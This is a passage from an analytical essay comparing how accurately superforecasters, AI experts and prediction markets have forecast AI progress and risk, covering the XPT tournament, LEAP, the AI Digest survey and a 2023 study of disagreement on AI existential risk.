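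Skill at political forecasting depended partly on knowledge of politics. Scores on tests of political knowledge had a correlation of about 0.2 with accuracy, as did scores on intelligence tests. The true effect of knowledge may be larger, because nearly all the volunteers were already well informed about politics. A superforecaster who starts forecasting AI still has the intelligence and the training in probability, but has to learn about AI.

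Working in a team correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.30. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues attribute the project's success to finding talented people, training them, putting them in teams, giving the best forecasters their own teams, and combining forecasts with new algorithms. Of these, a superforecaster who answers an AI survey alone has only the talent and the training.

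The people in the top 2% of a bell curve are on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If accuracy on politics had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy on AI, they would on average be 1.6 standard deviations above the mean on AI, which is in the top 6%. If the correlation were 0.2, they would be only half a standard deviation above it, just inside the top third. Either way, their political record would be some evidence of accuracy on AI, but in the second case someone else's moderate advantage in knowledge could outweigh it.

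### The comparison with intelligence analysts

Superforecasters are famous partly because of a claim that they beat professional intelligence analysts. In November 2013, the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepted communications. For data on this, people usually cite an unpublished 2015 study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA official who ran the tournament, and colleagues. The study covered 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, and fewer than a fifth of them had closed when the column appeared.

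Goldstein and colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with prices on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where analysts with access to classified information traded for points. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, reviewed the results in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022).

| Good Judgment Project forecast | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
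|---|---|
| The project's best algorithm | 34.7% less error (0.15 against 0.23) |
| The project's own prediction market | About the same |
| The forecasters' average | Notably worse |

The algorithm combined the volunteers' latest forecasts, giving more weight to people with better records, more expertise and higher test scores. It then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, which can help when forecasters have different information. For example, if three people start at 50% and each learns an independent fact that moves them to 70%, their average forecast is 70%, but someone who knew all three facts would be at about 93%. If all three had read the same article, 70% would be right and the push would make the forecast worse. The analysts' market didn't adjust its forecasts this way, so the 34.7% gap reflects the method as well as the people. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?*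 (2023), written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Leech and Yagudin report that a fair comparison left the volunteers with a 10% advantage, which was not statistically significant.

The study also had no separate group of superforecasters. Good Judgment has confirmed that the algorithm drew on both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin at first described the result as a win for superforecasters, as many others had, but corrected their review after readers objected.

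The market was not a good sample of expert opinion either. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, Mandel (2019) points out that the analysts who used the market were a small group who had chosen to take part. Christian Ruhl, commenting on Leech and Yagudin's review, added that analysts tend to specialise, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. He also suggested that people with access to secrets may give them too much weight.

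Even after these corrections, volunteers without classified information forecast more accurately than a market of analysts who had it, once a good algorithm had combined the volunteers' answers. Indirect evidence also suggests that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts if both groups had used prediction markets. The following year, Good Judgment ran a market for superforecasters alone, and its accuracy was not significantly different from the algorithm's. If the algorithm would have kept its lead over the analysts that year, the superforecasters' market would have beaten theirs by about a third. *Crowd Prediction Systems*, which used data from the same tournament, also found that choosing elite forecasters mattered much more than choosing between a market and a poll. But nobody has compared superforecasters and analysts directly on the same questions.

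The superforecasters' advantage over an ordinary market price seems to be small. *The copier line*, a 2026 analysis of ForecastBench, compared forecasters with the market prices they had been shown. The superforecasters' median had an error 0.017 lower than those prices did. The difference is significant on its own (p = 0.017), but not after correcting for the 527 forecasters in the analysis. That correction may be too strict for superforecasters, since people had singled them out before seeing the results.

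### Technical subjects

Infectious disease allows a better comparison with experts, because it is a technical subject and the experts forecast within their own field. Leech and Yagudin describe a project by the forecasting company Hypermind that put 217 questions to disease experts, experienced forecasters and people who were both. The experienced forecasters did 3% better than the average expert, and experts with forecasting experience did best. All the experts had volunteered to forecast, so they may have been better at it than most of their colleagues.

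In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock, who later co-led the Good Judgment Project, found that experts on a region did little better than people he called "dilettantes". Leech notes that the dilettantes in the main experiment were experts with doctorates who were forecasting outside their own area, and that undergraduates did far worse than either group. The finding therefore concerns how much a specialism adds to a general expert education. It is often taken to show that well-read amateurs match experts, but it provides little evidence about people with no training in the subject.

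New technology may be harder for generalists to forecast than disease. Kokotajlo interviewed a superforecaster who thought it fairly easy to forecast that computing hardware or solar panels would keep getting cheaper, but very difficult to forecast the appearance of something new. Leech and Yagudin suspected that expertise would help more in machine learning than in politics, because people need to understand how AI systems improve with scale before they can forecast AI progress. They were only 40% confident in this and had little data.

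### Forecasts over decades

According to Kokotajlo, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. The year 2100 is about 90 times as far away as 300 days. Tetlock once wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". In his early research, experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance for forecasts five years ahead.

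Historical predictions do little to settle the question. Luke Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, found that many were too vague to score. Others were precise, but scoring them required information that was secret, unreliable or no longer collected by the time they came due. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, also commissioned a preregistered study of old forecasts, but its results were hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

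In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists for the chance that various countries would carry out at least one verifiable nuclear test explosion and then declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he also asked about changes to national borders. Specialists had postgraduate education in a relevant discipline and regarded the topic as central to their professional identity. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

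The follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), scores how well each group separated events that happened from those that did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.97 means that a randomly chosen country that went nuclear had a 97% chance of having a higher forecast than a randomly chosen country that did not.

| Forecast | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
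|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| New nuclear powers, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The specialists' forecasts were hardly less accurate over longer periods, and their lead over the generalists grew. India, Pakistan and North Korea all became declared nuclear powers within 25 years. On average, the specialists had given each of them a 71% to 75% chance of doing so, and the generalists 51% to 54%. The specialists also gave lower chances than the generalists to most of the countries that did not. Brier scores calculated from each group's average forecasts, where lower is better, are about 0.03 for the specialists and about 0.055 for the generalists.

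This is the best evidence that long-range forecasting is possible, but only three countries on the list acquired nuclear weapons, so the result depends on a few cases. Tetlock and colleagues also acknowledge small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a flawed probability scale and little time for participants to think. Nobody had selected the generalists for accuracy, so they were not superforecasters. The study therefore shows that expertise can matter over 25 years, but not that experts would have beaten forecasters with proven skill.

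The political scientist Daniel Treisman, responding to the study, suggested that expertise helps most when events follow regular causes that outsiders don't easily see. Building a nuclear weapon, for example, takes known materials, technology and political motives. Borders change for many local reasons, and specialists had no clear advantage in forecasting those changes. AI timelines seem closer to the nuclear example, because progress depends partly on inputs that specialists can measure, such as computing power. Catastrophic risk seems more like border changes, because there are many possible routes to disaster and no agreement on which matter. If so, AI experts deserve more deference on when AGI will arrive than on whether it will cause a catastrophe.

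*The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* takes a harsher view of the XPT, arguing that its long-range forecasts are more like opinion polls than predictions because the number of things that could change along the way grows so quickly. The nuclear results show that this does not always make such forecasts useless, since people ranked the countries well even though a country's path to a bomb also has many steps.

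Long-range forecasts can at least be checked for one logical mistake, which is underestimating how quickly risk builds up. If the risk of an event is 1% a year, and each year is independent, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. People often make this mistake, and some may give nearly the same answer for 25 years as for five. Neither group in the XPT did so. The superforecasters' medians imply a risk of AI catastrophe of about 0.04% a year from 2030 to 2050 and 0.03% a year after that. The AI experts' medians imply about 0.24% and then 0.15%. This check therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's forecasts.

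### Events without precedent

Forecasting tournaments include few, if any, questions about unprecedented kinds of events. According to Kokotajlo's interviewee, the organisers of the IARPA tournament chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and colleagues limited their long-range study to things that change in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years.

Superforecasters usually start with a comparison class, a set of similar past cases, and adjust from there. This was the only technique taught in the Good Judgment Project's training that had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. It is much less useful when people can't agree on what counts as similar. If an event has not happened in *n* trials, a simple rule from the mathematician Laplace gives the chance that it will happen in the next one as 1/(*n* + 2). If the trials are 20 world-changing technologies, none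 of which wiped out humanity, the chance that AI will do so is about 4.5%. If they are the 2,000 or so centuries that humans have existed, the chance of extinction this century is about 0.05%. These two answers differ by a factor of about 90, while the XPT groups' medians for extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight.

Kokotajlo still thinks people should imitate superforecasters on questions about advanced AI, because their methods seem to be general ways of finding the truth rather than tricks that work only in politics. That is a good reason to use their methods but a weaker reason to adopt their forecasts, since two people can use the same methods with different comparison classes and reach different forecasts.

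A rare disaster can also change how forecasters rank. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the nuclear forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, the specialists' lead grew, but it disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war. Forecasters who built good records in a period without great disasters have had little chance to be penalised for underestimating them.

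### The argument for deferring to AI experts

The case for trusting AI experts has four premises:

1. They know things about AI that superforecasters do not.
2. What they know bears on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.
3. They can turn that knowledge into accurate probabilities.
4. They worry about AI because of what they know, and did not choose the field because they were already worried.

AI experts almost certainly know more about AI than superforecasters do, but much of that knowledge is about how to build AI systems, and the risk also depends on how governments, companies and armies will behave. An engineer may know less about those subjects than a superforecaster who has followed world politics for years.

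The weakest premise is that AI experts can produce accurate probabilities. Most have no record of scored forecasts, and people need feedback to learn how confident they should be. Leech and Yagudin point out that anyone can look up which forecasters have the best scores, but there is no similar way to find the experts with the best judgment. A policymaker may therefore have to choose between one of the best forecasters and an average expert, even if the best expert would beat both. Experts may also have professional reasons not to say what they think.

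The last premise is doubtful because people who already fear AI may be more likely to study its dangers, as may be true of the AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026. Tetlock and colleagues expected a similar problem with the nuclear specialists, who had an incentive to exaggerate the danger that made their work important. But the specialists were less alarmist than the generalists about most of the countries that never built a bomb. They gave Saudi Arabia a 6% chance of going nuclear within 25 years, for example, while the generalists gave it 14%. So specialists don't always exaggerate, though nuclear experts had decades of evidence about which countries had tried and failed to build weapons. AI risk experts have no comparable history to check their estimates against.

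### What would count as AI-specific forecasting skill

Both arguments are incomplete, because someone with a good record in political forecasting may know little about AI, and an AI expert may forecast poorly. Scoring forecasts on resolved questions about AI would partly address this by measuring AI-specific forecasting skill, which superforecasters, computer scientists and market traders could all have.

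To show skill at forecasting AI, a person would need to have answered many questions about it. If AI questions are like those in the Good Judgment Project, with a correlation of about 0.04 between scores on any two, a test of 40 questions would have a reliability of about 0.6, which is too low to rank individuals with much confidence. A test of 100 questions would reach about 0.8. The forecaster should also have recorded the answers before the outcomes were known, and should have beaten simple methods such as extending the current trend or copying the market price, because random guessing is too easy to beat.

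The questions should cover different things, such as benchmark scores, company revenue, regulation and accidents, and some should have deadlines at least two years away. Otherwise a person could succeed by being right about one thing. Suppose 30 out of 40 questions resolve in favour of faster progress than the trend. Someone who gives faster progress a 75% chance every time gets a Brier score of 0.19, clearly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, without showing any ability to tell one question from another. If only 20 of the next 40 questions resolve that way, the same answers will score 0.31. A forecaster with real skill at AI questions should stay ahead in both periods, including on the questions where progress turns out to be slow.

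## How accurate each group has been about AI

The resolved XPT questions are the closest thing so far to a test of AI-specific forecasting skill. The tournament asked 172 questions in 2022, and 38 of them had known outcomes by mid-2025. They covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that later happened.

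| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
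| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought each of the four outcomes unlikely, but the experts gave them roughly two to four times as much probability. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' probabilities and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters', which would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the outcomes were not independent, because the same improvements in language models raised the scores on all four. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, 8.6% for experts and 2.3% for superforecasters, and the evidence would favour the experts by only about 4 to 1. The right figure is probably closer to 4 than to 65.

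The experts' lead may also be based on very few people's forecasts. The institute reports that its domain experts gave a 9% probability of AGI by 2030, which is the median Hadshar reported for five AI experts. If a similar number answered the benchmark questions, replacing one or two of them could have changed the 24.6% figure considerably.

The finding that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress is better established, because a separate experiment produced the same result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes forecasts that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected from 2021 to 2023. Both groups predicted lower benchmark scores than AI systems went on to achieve.

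### Why the two groups still tied

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The two groups tied overall because the experts were more accurate on AI and the superforecasters were more accurate on other topics. For example, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, but the experts overestimated it by more.

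| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The overall tie between superforecasters and experts is little help in deciding whom to trust about AI, because most of the questions behind it were about other topics. If the four AI outcomes were treated as yes-or-no questions, superforecasters would have an average Brier score of 0.82, worse than the experts' 0.58. Superforecasters would need to do better by only about 0.03 on each of the other 34 questions to make up for that.

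The groups may still differ in skill despite the tie, because 38 questions are too few to reveal a modest advantage.

Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favours simple methods. If a forecaster correctly gives each of ten independent events a 5% chance, there is a 60% chance that none of them happens. In that case, an algorithm that always predicts no change gets a perfect score and beats the forecaster. Over hundreds of such questions the forecaster would score better, because each event that did happen would badly hurt the algorithm's score.

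Combining people's forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing the right group. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, more than five times the largest gap between groups. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat an extrapolation of the trend. Knowledge or practice still mattered, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about level with the bottom 3% of participants.

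### Accuracy and estimates of long-term risk

Accuracy on the XPT's near-term questions did not show whose estimates of extinction to believe, although the organisers had hoped it would. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of several risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. When it sorted participants into four groups by accuracy, the more accurate groups did not give consistently higher or lower estimates.

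The accuracy scores give no reason to move towards either the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI or the AI experts' 3%, because the most accurate people gave neither mostly low estimates nor mostly high ones.

The result also qualifies an earlier finding from the same tournament, that people who were good at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. People who were good at predicting real-world events showed no such tendency.

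The study is good evidence against a strong link between forecasting skill and risk estimates, but it could easily have missed a weak one. Accuracy on a small number of questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise weakens any correlation with it. Suppose each of the 169 participants had answered a dozen of the resolved questions, and scores on any two questions had a correlation of 0.04, as in the Good Judgment Project. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would then show up as about 0.17, and the study would have about a 40% chance of missing it. A true correlation of 0.6 would show up as about 0.35, which the study would almost certainly have detected.

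The institute measured accuracy across all subjects, including some, such as the price of hydrogen, that can be forecast without understanding AI. Accuracy on AI alone would be more relevant but hard to interpret with so few outcomes. All four AI results above came in higher than people expected, so a ranking based on them would mostly separate those who expected fast progress from those who didn't, regardless of skill.

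More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Their Brier scores on the question will be 0.98 and 0.83 respectively if he has, and both close to zero if he hasn't. The 2030 results will also show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views on extinction from those who don't.

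### Todd's scoring of later forecasts

The institute does not appear to have published its own scoring of LEAP. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is on the panel, compared some of the panel's forecasts and several from elsewhere with what had happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd 2026).

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
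|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who expected more than most panelists) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task on which AI succeeds 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in spring 2026 |
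| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The evidence that nearly everyone underestimated progress is strong, at least for the items in the table. The order of the groups is less certain. On task length, for example, experts and superforecasters had nearly the same medians in LEAP's eighth wave (3.4 and 3.5 hours).

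Scoring the forecasts in October also exaggerates the pattern of underestimation. Several of them are for the end of 2026, so only those that were too low could already be proved wrong. AI had passed 32% on FrontierMath by then, for example, so a forecast of 32% was already known to be too low. A forecast that AI would handle 20-hour tasks by the end of the year could not yet have been shown to be too high. Todd's own forecast that the revenue of leading AI companies would be $225 billion by the end of 2026 may also turn out to be too high.

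Todd also chose which questions to include in the self-assessment, but still reported several forecasts that were far too low. Of five formal forecasts, three fell within the ranges Todd had given, or still seemed likely to, and two were much too slow. If those were LEAP's usual 50% ranges, three out of five is close to what a well-calibrated forecaster would get. The problem was that both misses were large and in the same direction.

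LEAP gave its participants a low figure for AI-assisted work hours, which may explain part of their error on work tasks. Todd gives two other reasons for forecasting errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would continue, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also treated benchmark points as equal steps. If scores grow by a constant factor, rising from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as rising from 10% to 20%, so a score that looks negligible may be only a few doublings from the top.

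Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Most had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that there was none. Most of their misses were on questions about tests and company revenue, so the same people would have looked more accurate on a list with more questions about jobs, regulation or growth.

How accurate company leaders appear depends on which predictions are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is an anonymous website that tracks what it calls the loudest predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted four as misses, including Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code that year. The only correct prediction was that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad. Loud predictions are more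 likely to be extreme, so this is a poor sample of what company leaders expect. The Ledger is also stricter than Todd, whose rule of thumb was that events these leaders expected within six months took between six and 18 months. It counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd would call it only slightly optimistic.

### Forecasts for 2025 that were close or too high

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast what AI would do that year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, later analysed their answers. Most respondents found the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, but as a group they don't fit the usual definition of experts or superforecasters. Half expected machines that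 could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing bugs in software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
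| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, so people have not always underestimated AI. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified. Anyone who answered later could start from those figures, an advantage the table doesn't show.

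The AI Digest's respondents, who subscribed to a newsletter about AI, still apparently made a better forecast on FrontierMath than LEAP's panel of highly cited scientists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and made it earlier. They expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. In LEAP, which began months later, Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026 and was more optimistic than most of the panel.

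The same respondents were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Revenue was almost twice what they expected. Part of the error came from the survey, whose starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew nearly fivefold, so even someone who started from the true total and expected it to triple would have forecast too little, at $19.2 billion.

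Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI raised three ratings: cybersecurity (median forecast 60%), models' ability to act on their own (65%), and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (30%). Many respondents had doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help with such weapons. The three median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to judge respondents' accuracy.

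Specialists made a similar mistake. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study that asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters when AI would match a team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts said 2030 or later, but AI had already done so in early 2025. The experts knew a great deal about biology, so their mistake was probably to underestimate how good AI already was.

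The AI Digest survey is a second test of whether people with one view of AI's long-run future are more accurate about the near term. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but the two sides were about equally accurate. Epoch AI points out that a person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still have long timelines, if they think benchmark scores are a poor guide to performance in real work. People who disagree about timelines may therefore make the same benchmark forecasts, in which case a year of results can't settle their disagreement.

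### Mathematics

In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an open math problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, the median estimate was about 2054.

Less than two years later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). As many as 10,000 AI agents had worked on it together. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

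A median date of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of success by September 2026, if the chance is the same each year. LEAP's experts were more optimistic. Murphy and colleagues report that in late summer 2025 they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, or about 6% a year. Todd gave 7% for success by the end of 2027. One surprise at these odds would prove little, but the olympiad result and FrontierMath were surprises in the same direction.

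The people who built the tests were surprised too. When FrontierMath launched in late 2024, the best models solved 2% of its problems, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on mathematics and AI, describes a feeling that they would not pass 5% for years. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. If many AI researchers made the same assumption, that would help explain why people who knew the technology well were wrong by almost three decades.

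This record weakens the case for deferring to AI experts as a single group, because publishing machine learning research evidently doesn't guarantee a good sense of how fast the field will improve. The XPT's AI experts were less surprised by AI's progress in mathematics than superforecasters were, since they gave an AI an 8.6% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025 and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. But a much larger sample of AI researchers was badly wrong about a harder problem, even though they were surveyed two years later, when far better models were available.

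### Top market users

Much less is known about the accuracy of top market users. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists tracking accuracy by type of forecaster, including prediction markets, as work the field still has to do. The PNAS study of about a million forecasts scored whole platforms, so it doesn't show how accurate their leading users are about AI.

Individual results are hard to generalise from. Peter Wildeford, the Metaculus Pro Forecaster who also works on AI policy, came 14th of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who specialises in forecasting AI, came third. These results suggest that a good general record and close knowledge of AI can each go with accuracy on AI questions, but only ten questions resolved. If those questions were as loosely related as the ones in the Good Judgment Project, the ranking would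 have a reliability of only about 0.3, and many of the people near the top would not be there the following year.

The most recent direct comparison of superforecasters and a market was about politics. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared their forecasts for 16 races the day before the election. Superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket's prices 0.101, assuming the Democrat would win a close race in Alaska. A Republican win would have widened the gap. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and did the scoring itself, though anyone can check the results.

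Much of the superforecasters' lead came from greater confidence in the Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, who all won. Results in these races tend to be correlated, so the lead may reflect one correct judgement about the national mood. The comparison used the market price rather than the forecasts of Polymarket's best traders.

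## Why months of debate did not close the gap

After months of debate in the XPT, superforecasters and AI experts were almost as far apart as when they began. In April and May 2023 the organisers tried again with 22 people, a single topic and far more discussion per person. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the extra discussion made little difference. The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the eleven "sceptics" and fell from 25% to 20% among the eleven "concerned" participants. The highest estimate among the sceptics, 2%, was still below the lowest among the concerned, 2.4%.

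Much of this small movement had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to governments and the public having begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One sceptic had said there was a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They then realised that the forecast must already be too low, and multiplied it by ten.

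### How the study worked

An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse, starting before 2100, that kept the world's population below 1 million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive and working would not count, so these figures are not comparable with Samotsvety's 25%.

Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. All had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had given good reasons. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected each of them to put the risk above 10%.

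Over eight weeks, participants debated on a private forum, and each had a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks. On the calls they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of these and about an hour each on four questions.

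Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement:

- The groups had not engaged enough with each other's arguments, or the wrong people had taken part.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
- They disagreed about something more basic than AI, such as what counts as good evidence.

### Whether they had heard the arguments

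Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, favoured the first explanation. He argued that many XPT participants had hardly met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most, had similar complaints. He said that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions, and that he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

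The 2023 study was partly a reply to such criticism. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, who was then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. At the end, everyone listed the three best arguments on each side, and each group described the other's case much as the other group did.

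Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against Alexander's explanation in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, because the sceptics had already taken part in the XPT. Anyone persuaded by the arguments there would no longer have been below 1% and could not have joined this study. The study therefore shows that more discussion does little to move people who have already heard the case and rejected it. A superforecaster new to the subject might react differently.

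### Measuring how much a crux matters

To compare cruxes, the study used a measure called value of information (VOI), which is how much a person expects to learn about the risk from finding out whether an event happens. Suppose *p* is their current estimate of the risk and *c* is the chance they give the event. Their estimate will become *q*₁ if it happens and *q*₀ if it doesn't. Then:

VOI = *c* × KL(*q*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × KL(*q*₀, *p*)

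KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new estimate *q* is from an old estimate *p*:

KL(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

KL divergence comes from the log score, an alternative to the Brier score that uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If *q* is the right probability, KL is the average improvement in log score from reporting *q* instead of *p*. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because many of the changes were between very small probabilities, which would barely affect a measure based on squared errors.

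In the study's example, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of happening. They would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it happens and raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent, since 20% of 6.2% plus 80% of 29.7% is 25%. With logarithms to base 10, the two divergences are 0.0536 and 0.0025, so the VOI is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127.

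If this person learned for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe, the VOI would be 0.244, the highest possible. The crux's VOI is about 5% of that. Although the crux could cut the person's estimate by three-quarters, its VOI is low because there is an 80% chance that the estimate will hardly change.

The example is typical of the best questions in the study. Rosenberg and colleagues identified the most informative question for each participant. Its answer was worth 5.3% as much as perfect knowledge to the median concerned participant and 9.5% as much to the median sceptic. Even these figures may be too high, because the largest of more than 30 rough estimates is probably inflated by chance.

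A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together, so the study also measured the value of discrimination (VOD). If two people's estimates are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is:

D(*a*, *b*) = KL(*a*, *b*) + KL(*b*, *a*)

The VOD is their disagreement now minus the disagreement they should expect once they know whether the crux happened:

VOD = D(*a*, *b*) − [*c* × D(*a*₁, *b*₁) + (1 − *c*) × D(*a*₀, *b*₀)]

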